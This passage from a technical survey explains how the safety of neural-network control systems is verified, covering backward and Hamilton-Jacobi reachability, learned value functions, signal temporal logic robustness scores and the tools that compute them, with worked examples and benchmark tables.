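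The bounds must hold wherever the unknown state could be, which at first means the system's whole operating domain. Over such a large region, many neurons cross their kinks and the relaxations are loose. Domain refinement reduces this problem by using the computed box as the domain for another round. For example, take the small loop without disturbance, the domain [−1, 2] and the target [0.5, 1]. The linear bounds from the previous section, with lower slopes 1 and 0, give

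(2/3)x − 1/3 ≤ x' ≤ (1/3)x + 1/3.

The upper bound reaches 0.5 only if x ≥ 0.5, so the first box is [0.5, 2]. In the second round, neither neuron crosses its kink, so the bounds coincide and give the exact result, [1, 2].

An earlier method, DRIP, used this refinement for linear plants, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones. They compared their version, DRiPy, with HyBReach-MILP, the previous best tool, over five backward steps. DRiPy's boxes were more than 40 times smaller for a simple car with four state variables and more than 2,900 times smaller for a rotating aircraft with six. DRiPy was also faster on both. HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit, which accounts for part of the difference.

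Hybrid zonotopes can make the backward set exact. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some symbols can take only the values −1 and 1, and linear equations link the symbols. A two-valued symbol can record which side of the kink in its activation function a neuron's input falls on. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state several steps later. Restricting the initial states to the start set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later states to the target gives the backward set without inverting the network.

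Each neuron whose input range crosses its kink adds a two-valued symbol. Each symbol can double the number of cases, as splitting does, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit how many are used. A neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to h > 0 has a triangular relaxation of area −lh/2. They describe the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and use the relaxation for the others.

Zhang and Xu's demonstration has two carts, four state variables and two networks, one with four units and one with eight. By the fifth step, nine neurons had crossed the kinks in their activation functions. The four-unit network models the plant, so the computed sets are exact for that network but not for the carts. Zhang and Xu say forward analysis is usually preferable for proving safety, because the set of starting states is much smaller than the operating domain. If a proof fails, however, the backward set contains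 the starting states that lead to the violation.

### Combining forward and backward passes

FABRIC, a strategy by Akinwande and colleagues, runs forward from the start set for most of the horizon and backward from the target for the remaining steps. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, it checks that no forward set touches the unsafe set and that the last forward set misses every backward "may" set. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it checks that the last forward set lies entirely inside a backward "must" set.

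The "must" sets need a different construction because they have to lie inside the true set. The most successful of three methods, CRISP, samples points from the outer box and keeps those whose successors all lie in the goal. It then finds a large box within the convex hull of these points. Sampling does not prove that the whole box enters the goal, so a forward over-approximation must confirm this. For the aircraft, the goal has volume 1, and the certified boxes five steps earlier have volumes of about 0.0007, so a forward set has little room to fit inside them.

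The comparison with forward analysis alone covers three problems, each with networks of three sizes. For the largest networks, the times in seconds were:

| Problem | State variables | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Simple car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
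| Rotating aircraft | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One forward run checks both requirements, so the comparison below uses the sum of the two FABRIC times. FABRIC was 3.7 times faster for the car, but took about twice as long for the aircraft and nearly eight times as long for the cart. The car result calls for caution because the published problem description gives starting speeds of about 1.5 but an operating domain that contains only speeds from −1 to 1. Unless this is a misprint, the backward sets could leave out states that the car visits. All these results are for discrete-time models.

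### States that no controller could save

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it solves, finds the states from which no controller can guarantee safety. Let g(x) be the safety margin of state x, typically its distance from the unsafe set, with zero or negative values inside that set. The value function V(τ, x) is the smallest margin over a horizon of τ seconds when the controller acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) define the backward reachable tube as the states from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance leads to failure within the horizon. These are the states where V ≤ 0.

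The value function satisfies

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x).

Here H is the largest value of ∇V · f(x, u, d) that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance d, where f gives the plant's rate of change. The second term ensures that the smallest future margin, V, does not exceed the present margin, g. Where V is below g, the worst moment is still to come. As the system moves towards that moment, the effect of its motion on V cancels the effect of the shrinking remaining time, so ∂V/∂τ = H.

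An unstable plant shows both cases. Let dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and let x ≥ 2 be unsafe, so g = 2 − x. If x ≤ 1, the command −1 stops the state from rising, so the current margin is the smallest and V = g. If x > 1, the state rises even under the command −1. Its distance above 1 then grows in proportion to e^t, which gives V = 1 − (x − 1)e^τ. With one second left, V is zero at x = 1 + 1/e, about 1.37. States between 1.37 and 2 are not yet unsafe, but no permitted command can keep x below 2 for the remaining second.

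The same equation can check a fixed controller if H uses that controller's command instead of the best one. With u = −0.5x, the state grows in proportion to e^(t/2), and every start from about 1.21 upwards fails within a second. The starts between 1.21 and 1.37 therefore fail because of the controller. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the network's possible commands at each state, then assume the worst command within those bounds. This lowers H and enlarges the unsafe set, so the analysis stays sound. They mainly apply the method to controllers that act on uncertain state estimates.

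The traditional solver stores V at the points of a grid. It begins with V = g and increases τ in small steps. At each step it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, updates V from H, and lowers V to g wherever V exceeds g. With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At four bytes per point, the six-dimensional grid needs four terabytes for a single value of τ. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five dimensions. Attempts at seven dimensions used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated numerical errors.

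### Fitting a network to the equation

DeepReach replaces the grid with a network that takes τ and x as inputs and outputs V. Training does not require the true values of V. At randomly chosen points, the loss measures how far the left side of the equation is from zero. A second term penalises deviations from V = g at τ = 0. Without this term, a constant function below g would also fit, because its slopes are zero and it satisfies the equation. If the constant were negative, every state would be classified as unsafe.

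Since the equation contains slopes, the network must represent them accurately. A ReLU network has constant slopes between its kinks, so Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions as activations. They first trained the network at τ = 0 and then gradually extended the horizon. A later version, described in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), outputs V = g + τN(τ, x), where N is the network. The condition at τ = 0 then always holds, so the second loss term is unnecessary.

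Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated DeepReach on a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten. The computation DeepReach needs depends on how complicated the value function V is, not directly on the number of dimensions. The slopes of V also give a safety controller, which chooses the command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

### The safety margin as a reinforcement learning target

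Reinforcement learning can estimate a similar value function from observed transitions, without the plant's equations. In discrete time, let V(x) be the smallest margin over the whole future under the best controller. The smallest number in a sequence is either the first number or the smallest of the rest, so

V(x) = min{g(x), maxᵤ V(x')},

where x' is the state that follows x under command u. This equation has too many solutions. If g never falls below −5, then V = −5 everywhere satisfies it too.

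Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), maxᵤ V(x')}.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues. If the episode ends now, only the present margin counts. If two candidate functions differ by at most e, taking the maximum over commands and the minimum with g cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states this result for values of state-command pairs, the form that many reinforcement learning algorithms use.

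After observing a transition from x to x' under its current policy, the learner computes the target

y = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), V(x')}

and moves V(x) part of the way towards y. Suppose γ = 0.9, the present margin is 3 and the next state has value −1. The target is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so the danger ahead outweighs the comfortable present margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the margin as its reward, would use 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = 2.1. Sums let good moments compensate for a crash: a run with margins 5, 5, −1, 5, 5 has a higher total than one that stays at 1 throughout, although only the second run is safe.

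Discounting can also make a state look safe when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the margin is 1 until a crash in k steps and −1 from then on. Repeated substitution gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when the crash is at least 69 steps away. *λ-Reachability* notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1, but convergence slows because each update removes less error.

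*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update, intended to keep the discount without this distortion. The update's solution has the same zero boundary as the original reachability problem. In the paper's numerical experiments, the learned boundaries closely matched Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

Reach-avoid problems need two margins. Let ℓ(x) ≤ 0 in the goal and c(x) > 0 in the obstacles. The discrete-time counterpart of the equation that Bansal and Tomlin give is

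W(x) = max{c(x), min{ℓ(x), minᵤ W(x')}}.

Over a finite horizon, W ≤ 0 exactly where the controller can reach the goal without entering an obstacle on the way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives a run the value βᵏ if it first reaches the goal safely after k steps, where β is the discount factor, and 0 if it never does. βᵏ shrinks as k grows but stays positive, so discounting does not change which states have a positive value under a given policy. But with β = 0.98, reaching the goal after 500 steps has a value of only 0.00004, and a trained network's error could easily be larger than that.

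### What guarantee remains after learning

If a value function is exact, every state with V > 0 can be kept safe. This isn't guaranteed for a learned value function, because training checks the equation only at sampled points and never satisfies it perfectly. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that DeepReach converges uniformly to the true value function as training error goes to zero, but this doesn't certify any particular network. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning also needs a large number of samples and tends to forget what it learned earlier.

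The direction of the error matters because unsafe states may count as safe if the learned value is too high, whereas a value that is too low makes some safe states count as unsafe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepReach's loss penalises both errors equally. On a two-aircraft pursuit problem with six state variables, DeepReach's value was too high at about half of the sampled states, and it classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

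ConDR is designed to learn a function that never exceeds the true value. It outputs g minus a positive correction, so V ≤ g, and its loss pushes ∂V/∂τ − H down to −ε instead of zero. Other loss terms keep it from classifying every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem lies below the true value by at most ετ. In the unstable example, ε = 0.02 would move the one-second boundary from 1.368 to 1.361. The trained network only approximates that solution, but on the pursuit problem it stayed at or below the true value at 99 per cent of the states and classified 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

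They also used each learned function as a safety filter, which lets an ordinary controller act until V ≤ 0 and then takes over. MADR, the other method in the comparison, extends DeepReach with training values from simulated runs. The collision rates were:

| Problem | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 state variables, direct pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
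| Pursuit, 6 state variables, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 state variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

In the first two rows, every run started from a state that the grid solution classified as safe, so the collisions in ConDR's 7.8 per cent were all avoidable. No grid solution was available for the last two problems, so some of those runs may have started from states where no controller could have stayed safe.

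A check after training can enlarge the learned unsafe set to make up for errors. Suppose V ≤ g and ∂V/∂τ − H ≤ δ everywhere. Subtracting δτ from V lowers the left side of the second inequality by δ, so the new function cannot exceed the true value. The states with V ≤ δT therefore include every truly unsafe state over a horizon T.

It is difficult to establish δ everywhere. Givens and colleagues tested 200,000 random points and took the 198,137th smallest violation as δ. With 99.9 per cent confidence, violations stay below this value on 99 per cent of the sampled region. The remaining 1 per cent could still contain larger errors near the unsafe set, so the researchers do not call the enlarged set a formal certificate.

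A safety controller can perform badly even when the learned set contains every unsafe state. When Givens and colleagues removed the loss terms that prevent every state from being labelled unsafe, the learned set contained every dangerous state in the three-variable pursuit problem. The safety filter then took over all the time, and the collision rate rose to 34.8 per cent, about twice the rate without a filter.

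## How does signal temporal logic score a trajectory?

Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 for checking simulation traces, and at first a formula was either true or false for a given trace. A car that kept 20 metres more than the safe distance therefore got the same result as one that kept 2 centimetres more. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defined a numerical score, called the formula's robustness, for a closely related logic. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated it for STL.

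### The operators and their scores

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a function of the state with a constant. Its robustness is the margin by which the comparison holds or fails. Operators build larger formulas from formulas φ and ψ, and each operator has a rule for computing the larger formula's robustness from that of its parts. In the table, r(φ, t) is the robustness of φ evaluated from time t.

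| Formula | Everyday example | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | The fridge is at 2 °C or more | f(x(t)) − c |
| not φ | The door is not open | −r(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | The oven is off and the door is locked | The smaller of r(φ, t) and r(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | The bus or the train is running | The larger of r(φ, t) and r(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | The fridge stays cold for the next 8 hours | The smallest r(φ, t + k) for k in [a, b] |
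| eventually[a, b] φ | A bus comes within 10 minutes | The largest r(φ, t + k) for k in [a, b] |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | Someone stays with the child until a parent arrives, within the hour | See below |

The score of an "and" or "always" formula is the lowest score among its parts, because every part must hold. The score of an "or" or "eventually" formula is the highest, because only one part must hold. "If φ then ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ".

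"Until" requires that ψ hold at some moment in the interval and that φ hold from now up to and including that moment. Its score is

r(φ until[a, b] ψ, t) = max over k in [a, b] of min{r(ψ, t + k), min over j in [0, k] of r(φ, t + j)}.

The inner minimum is φ's lowest score leading up to a candidate time k. The next minimum is the smaller of that score and ψ's score at k, and the maximum is the largest such value over all candidate times.

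An operator's time interval starts when the operator is evaluated, so a nested operator can measure time from an event. In a typical circuit requirement from Maler and Ničković, the absolute value of a signal x must always be below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value of x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second part is written always(if the trigger rises, then eventually[0, 600] always[0, 300] (−1 < x < 1)).

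### A worked score

The small loop from the earlier sections halves its state at each step, so from x = 2 it produces 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. The requirement is "eventually within 3 steps |x| is at most 0.3, and always x is at most 2.5".

| Step | x | Margin for "at most 0.3" | Margin for "at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.25 |

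The "eventually" part scores 0.05, the largest number in its column. The "always" part scores 0.5, the smallest in its column. The "and" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the whole formula scores 0.05.

For an example of "until", take "x is at least 0.3 until it is at most 0.6", again within 3 steps. The margins of the first condition are 1.7, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.05, and those of the second are −1.4, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.35. Step 3 has the best margin for the second condition, but the first condition has failed by then, so step 3 scores −0.05. Step 2 scores min{0.1, 0.2} = 0.1. This is the highest score of the four steps, so it is the formula's score.

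Nested formulas need a score at more than one starting time. An example is the first section's requirement, "Whenever the distance falls below the safe distance, restore it within 2 s". Suppose the margin, which is the distance minus the safe distance, is 3, −1, −2, 1 and 4 metres at successive seconds. At each second, the if-then formula scores the largest margin from that second to 2 s later, which gives 3, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The outer "always" takes the smallest of these, so the requirement's score is 1. In *STLCG++*, Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) call a list of scores, one for each starting time, a robustness trace.

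Published definitions of "until" differ, which can change whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. Kapoor and colleagues use the rule above, as does *ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026). *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) only requires φ to hold from the start of the interval. Take "x is at most 1.5 until |x| is at most 0.3" with the interval [2, 3]. The small trajectory starts at 2, which breaks the first condition, so it scores −0.5 under the rule above. Under the *GradSTL* definition, steps 0 and 1 don't count, so it scores 0.05.

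An interval can also extend past the last sample, so scoring needs a rule for the missing samples. Alcan uses only the samples that exist. If the interval contains none, "eventually" scores minus infinity and "always" scores plus infinity. An "always" requirement on steps 10 to 20 of an eight-step trajectory therefore gets a perfect score even though nothing has been checked. Kapoor and colleagues instead extend the signal with its last value or another number that the user chooses.

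### What a positive score proves

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. If the score is zero, either is possible. For example, at x = 2.5, both "x ≤ 2.5" and "x < 2.5" have a score of zero, but only the first is true.

The size of the score tells us how far a trajectory can safely be disturbed: any trajectory that stays closer to it than that has the same verdict. Fainekos and Pappas prove this for scores in which each predicate's score is itself a distance in the state space. They measure the distance between two trajectories by the largest gap between them at any moment. The ideal margin, which they call the robustness degree, is the distance from a trajectory to the nearest one with the opposite verdict. Finding it requires the set of all satisfying trajectories, which is rarely available, but the recursive rules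 give a score that is never larger in size than this margin.

In the worked example, any trajectory whose values each differ by less than 0.05 from the original 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 also satisfies the formula. The limit is exact here, since raising the last value from 0.25 to just above 0.3 violates the formula. The first value alone could rise by almost 0.5, but the score is a single number and can't give a separate tolerance for each step.

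The score can understate the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and the requirement "always, x is between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1". Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true margin is 2. The score is only 1, because "or" takes the larger of the two ranges' separate margins, and both are 1. In a more extreme case, the same signal scores 0 on "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", which no signal can violate. The score is exact when a trajectory satisfies a formula that uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates.

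Donzé and Maler score a predicate by the value of its function instead of by a distance. They guarantee that the verdict stays the same if every predicate's value changes by less than the score at every moment. Equivalent predicates can have different scores, so the score can't be read directly as a tolerance on the state. The conditions |x| ≤ 0.3, x² ≤ 0.09 and 10|x| ≤ 3 are equivalent, but at x = 0.25 their scores are 0.05, 0.0275 and 0.5. An increase in x of slightly more than 0.05 breaks all three, so treating the last score as a tolerance on x would overestimate the true tolerance tenfold.

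These guarantees cover the times at which the signal was sampled, and Fainekos and Pappas also give conditions for extending them to continuous time. The signal must not be able to move further between two samples than the score allows, and the samples must be dense enough for the formula's time limits. A score can also cover other starting states if the distance between their trajectories is bounded. In the small loop, the gap between two trajectories halves at each step, so the score of 0.05 from x = 2 covers every start between 1.95 and 2.05.

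### What the score hides

Minimum and maximum each return only one of their inputs, so the robustness of a whole formula comes from one predicate at one moment. In the worked example, the trajectory 2.45, 2.45, 2.45, 0.25 scores 0.05, the same as the original, although it stays just below the limit of 2.5 for three steps while the original moves steadily away from the limit.

Robustness also doesn't measure how much time a trajectory has to spare. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must be positive at some point in a given interval. All three reach the same peak, but one is positive for much of the interval, the second spikes briefly, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. They have the same robustness, although a slight delay makes the third one fail. The worked example has the same weakness, because it first meets "|x| is at most 0.3" at step 3, the last permitted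 step. If the controller starts one step late, the trajectory is 2, 2, 1, 0.5 and the score falls to −0.2.

Donzé and Maler therefore define a second score, time robustness. For a predicate, it measures how long the current truth value has lasted or will last, with a negative sign if the predicate is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these durations. The result bounds how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. Requiring a larger margin in the signal's value usually leaves less slack in time.

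When a formula mixes units, its score depends on which units are used. Chevallier and colleagues test their software on a medical robot whose requirements include keeping to a speed limit and avoiding furniture. Suppose such a robot stays 0.2 m/s below the speed limit and 0.5 m away from the desk. "And" takes the smaller number, so the score is the speed margin, 0.2. If speed is measured in km/h instead, the speed margin becomes 0.72, and the score is now the desk margin, 0.5. The robot still satisfies the formula, but the score has changed, and so has the requirement that appears most critical. Dividing each margin by a typical value for its quantity removes the units, but somebody has to choose those values, and the choice affects which requirement sets the score.

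Other scoring methods take every moment of the trajectory into account, but they have drawbacks. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) compares robustness with several alternatives, including one that gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values for "and" and "always". Under that rule, a condition with a value of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 over one step but 0.005 over 50 steps, so the score depends on the length of the requirement. Repeating a condition, as in "φ and φ", also lowers the score. Robustness has neither problem because it takes the minimum, and the minimum of equal numbers is the same number.

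### Computing the score quickly

A single evaluation takes little computation, but training a controller or planning a route can require thousands of evaluations and their derivatives. Researchers therefore write the rules as operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers that machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and JAX process in bulk. "Not", "and" and "or" combine robustness traces entry by entry. The temporal operators account for most of the computation because each entry depends on many moments.

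**STLCG**, by Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, works through the signal backwards. For an "eventually" that extends to the end of the signal, the score at each step is the larger of the current margin and the score one step later. This requires little memory, but a signal with T samples takes T steps that must run one after another. Kapoor and colleagues found that moving STLCG from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, which performs many operations at once, made almost no difference to how its running time grew.

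**STLCG++** computes all starting times simultaneously. It copies the signal into a table with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside that column's interval, and takes the maximum of each column. For "|x| is at most 0.3 now or one step later", the small trajectory gives this table:

| | From step 0 | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | −1.7 | masked | masked | masked |
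| Step 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | masked | masked |
| Step 2 | masked | −0.2 | −0.2 | masked |
| Step 3 | masked | masked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For a signal of T samples, the table has about T² entries. The "until" operator adds a third dimension, with a layer for each moment at which its second condition could hold, so the table has about T³ entries if the interval is as long as the signal. At 512 samples, that is 134 million entries instead of 262,000.

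Kapoor and colleagues timed both methods on six formulas with signals of up to 512 samples. On a graphics processor, masking took 78 to 98 per cent less time than STLCG. It was also faster on an ordinary processor, except for "until" in JAX, where it took about nine times as long. They suspect JAX's memory allocation is responsible, since the same formula ran faster with masking in PyTorch.

**ScanSTL**, which Alcan published in October 2026, avoids both the long sequence and the large table. The maximum of a list doesn't depend on how its entries are grouped, so a processor can find the maximum of 512 numbers in nine rounds by comparing 256 pairs at once, then 128 pairs of the results, and so on. An associative scan extends this to compute the result for every starting time. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of T, while total work and storage grow in proportion to T.

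"Until" seems to resist such grouping, because a later moment counts only if the first condition has held up to then. Alcan's solution is to summarise each stretch of the signal by two numbers. A is the smallest margin of the first condition in the stretch, and C is the "until" score that the stretch would have on its own. An earlier stretch (A₁, C₁) and a later one (A₂, C₂) combine into

(min{A₁, A₂}, max{C₁, min{A₁, C₂}}).

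In the "until" example above, steps 0 and 1 give (0.7, −0.4), and steps 2 and 3 give (−0.05, 0.1). A processor can compute these two pairs at the same time. Combining them gives (−0.05, 0.1), and the second number, 0.1, is the score found earlier.

For intervals of limited length, ScanSTL cuts the signal into blocks as long as the interval. Each interval is then either one whole block or the end of one block and the beginning of the next. With blocks of three samples, for instance, samples 2 to 4 combine the last two samples of the first block with the first sample of the second. ScanSTL computes the partial results for these ends and beginnings once and reuses them.

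Alcan compared the three methods in JAX on nine formulas. On an ordinary processor, ScanSTL's average speed advantage, calculated as a geometric mean, grew with the length of the signal:

| Samples | Compared with STLCG | Compared with STLCG++ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
| 512 | 140 times as fast | 243 times as fast |

ScanSTL's speed advantage was largest for "until". For a formula that nests "until" inside "always", ScanSTL took 0.027 ms at 512 samples, compared with 109 ms for STLCG and 183 ms for STLCG++. The advantage was smaller on a graphics processor, where masking was faster for "always" and "eventually" at 128 and 512 samples, but ScanSTL was about 1.2 times as fast as masking at 2,048. ScanSTL evaluated an "until" over two million samples in less than 0.1 ms.

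Memory can matter more than speed. In one of Alcan's simulations, a robot dog must stay within a metre of a person until the person reaches safety, then visit two places and return to its dock. With 300 samples, each table STLCG++ builds for the "until" part takes about 259 megabytes, while ScanSTL's corresponding scan results take 10 kilobytes. Alcan stopped compiling the STLCG++ version because it was taking more than two minutes. Repairing a 500-sample plan that violated the requirement took 7 ms with ScanSTL and 11 s with STLCG.

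These savings depend on exact minimum and maximum operations. The grouping rule for "until" does not hold for the smooth substitutes that training often uses, and ScanSTL's smooth version of that operator needs computation and memory that grow with T² when the interval has no upper limit.

### A formally verified implementation

An error in the scoring software could make a violating trajectory look safe. GradSTL reduces this risk by deriving its code from a formal proof. Chevallier and colleagues defined the scoring rules in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that, in the limit where the smoothing disappears, a positive score means the formula is true and a negative score means it is false. They also proved that the derivative is correct. Isabelle then generated the OCaml program that PyTorch calls during training.

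GradSTL also accepts samples at irregular times, whereas STLCG, STLCG++ and ScanSTL assume constant spacing. As it moves from one sample to the next, it subtracts the elapsed time from the interval. An interval of [5, 10] at time 0 becomes [2.7, 7.7] at time 2.3 and [−2.7, 2.3] at time 7.7. The last interval contains zero, so the current sample counts.

The proof covers the sign of the score but not its size. GradSTL's rule for "always" uses the remaining time offset as a number alongside the predicate's margin, although the offset is a time and the margin may be a distance or a speed. For "always x is at most 1.5" on the small trajectory, the standard score is −0.5 because the first value is 2. With smoothing turned off and one second between samples, GradSTL's rule replaces this −0.5 with the first sample's offset, 0, and the whole formula scores 0. The soundness theorem still holds because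 it does not cover a score of zero, but the score no longer shows that the trajectory violates the requirement.

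## How can an STL formula be proved for every starting state?

A robustness score describes one trajectory, but a proof has to cover every trajectory from the start set. One way to prove the formula is to apply the scoring rules to reachable sets instead of single states. Each predicate then has an interval of margins at each step, from the smallest margin of any state in the reachable set to the largest.

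### Scoring a sequence of sets

The minimum of the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] is [min{a, c}, min{b, d}]. The maximum follows the same pattern, and "not" turns [a, b] into [-b, -a]. The final interval contains the score of every trajectory, so every trajectory satisfies the formula if the lower end is positive and violates it if the upper end is negative.

The previous section scored the small loop from x = 2 on the requirement "eventually within 3 steps |x| is at most 0.3, and always x is at most 2.5". From the whole start set [1, 2], the exact reachable sets give these margins:

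| Step | Set | Margin for "at most 0.3" | Margin for "at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [−1.7, −0.7] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [−0.7, −0.2] | [1.5, 2] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.2, 0.05] | [2, 2.25] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [0.05, 0.175] | [2.25, 2.375] |

The "eventually" part scores [0.05, 0.175] and the "always" part scores [0.5, 1.5]. The whole formula scores [0.05, 0.175], and its lower end is positive, so the requirement holds from every starting state.

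Interval arithmetic produced the wider sets [1, 2], [0, 1.5], [−0.75, 1.5] and [−1.5, 1.875] for the same loop. With these, the "always" part still scores [0.5, 1.5], but the "eventually" part and the whole formula both score [−1.2, 0.3]. Since this interval contains zero, the result is "unknown".

In *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) call this extension interval STL and prove that it is sound. They also allow uncertain predicates, such as one whose threshold is known only to lie between 0.68 and 0.72. They call the third verdict "undefined" instead of "unknown".

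A verdict can be undefined because the computed sets are loose, or because some starting states satisfy the formula and others violate it. If the small loop had to bring |x| down to 0.2 within 3 steps, starts below 1.6 would succeed and starts above 1.6 would fail. Even the exact sets would then give [−0.05, 0.075], and the verdict for the whole start set would remain undefined.

The scoring can lose information even when the sets are exact. Every number satisfies "x is at most 0.8 or x is at least 0.7". On the set [0.5, 1], both predicates have margins in [−0.2, 0.3], so the "or" also scores [−0.2, 0.3]. The true lowest score is 0.05, at x = 0.75. The calculation gives −0.2 because it combines the worst state for the first predicate, x = 1, with the worst state for the second, x = 0.5. Baird and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the formula contains no "not" and no predicate's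 margin falls when a state variable rises. This example fails the second condition because the margin of "x is at most 0.8" falls as x rises.

In one of their simulations, a controller moves a mass whose position must meet timed requirements. The interval was exact at 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10 per cent too wide at 116. Computing it took 1.4 ms on average, compared with 15 ms for the exact range. The test used a disturbance of only 0.001 per step, which kept the sets narrow, and a controller that was not a neural network.

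### Why "eventually" is harder than "always"

For "always", a tool must bound the lowest margin over all trajectories and steps, and it can minimise over them in either order. For "eventually", each trajectory has its own best margin, and the tool must bound the lowest of these. Interval scoring reverses this order by first finding the lowest margin in each set and then taking the best of these over time. The result is never too high, so the method is sound, but it is positive only if the whole set lies inside the goal at some step. As the first section noted, this test can fail when trajectories reach the goal at different times.

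Take the plant x' = x − 0.5, again with starts in [1, 2], and the goal |x| ≤ 0.3 within 4 steps:

| Step | Set | Margin for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [−1.7, −0.7] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1.2, −0.2] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−0.7, 0.3] |
| 3 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.2, 0.3] |
| 4 | [−1, 0] | [−0.7, 0.3] |

The goal is 0.6 wide and each step covers only 0.5, so no trajectory can jump over it. The lowest score of any trajectory is 0.05, from the starts 1.25 and 1.75. But the reachable set is always 1 wide, so it never fits inside the goal. Interval scoring therefore gives [−0.2, 0.3], which means "unknown", even though every set in the table is exact.

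The halving loop did not have this problem with the same goal because its trajectories stay in the goal once they enter, so the whole set is inside when the last one arrives. Here the early trajectories leave before the late ones arrive.

Splitting the start set helps if the parts are small enough. Halves are still too wide. From [1, 1.5], the sets after two and three steps are [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], and each extends 0.2 beyond the goal. Quarters are small enough. The first is inside the goal at step 2, the middle two at step 3, and the last at step 4. The lowest margin is 0.05 for each quarter, so the combined bound is exact.

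Disturbances can separate trajectories that start from the same state. Suppose every trajectory starts at 1.25 and a disturbance of up to ±0.05 acts at each step. The reachable set is [0.15, 0.35] after two steps and [−0.4, −0.1] after three, and neither set fits entirely inside the goal. Yet every trajectory succeeds, because any that is above 0.3 after two steps is in the goal after three, between −0.25 and −0.1. A tool can prove this by splitting the set at step 2 and following the two pieces separately.

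In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) accept the restriction to a common step. They look for an order in which to run several trained controllers so that a robot visits regions as required. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, records which parts of the task are complete. It moves to the next state only if the entire computed set lies in the next region at a single step. If no set within the horizon lies entirely in that region, the method treats the controller as unable to reach it.

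### Model checking with reachable sets

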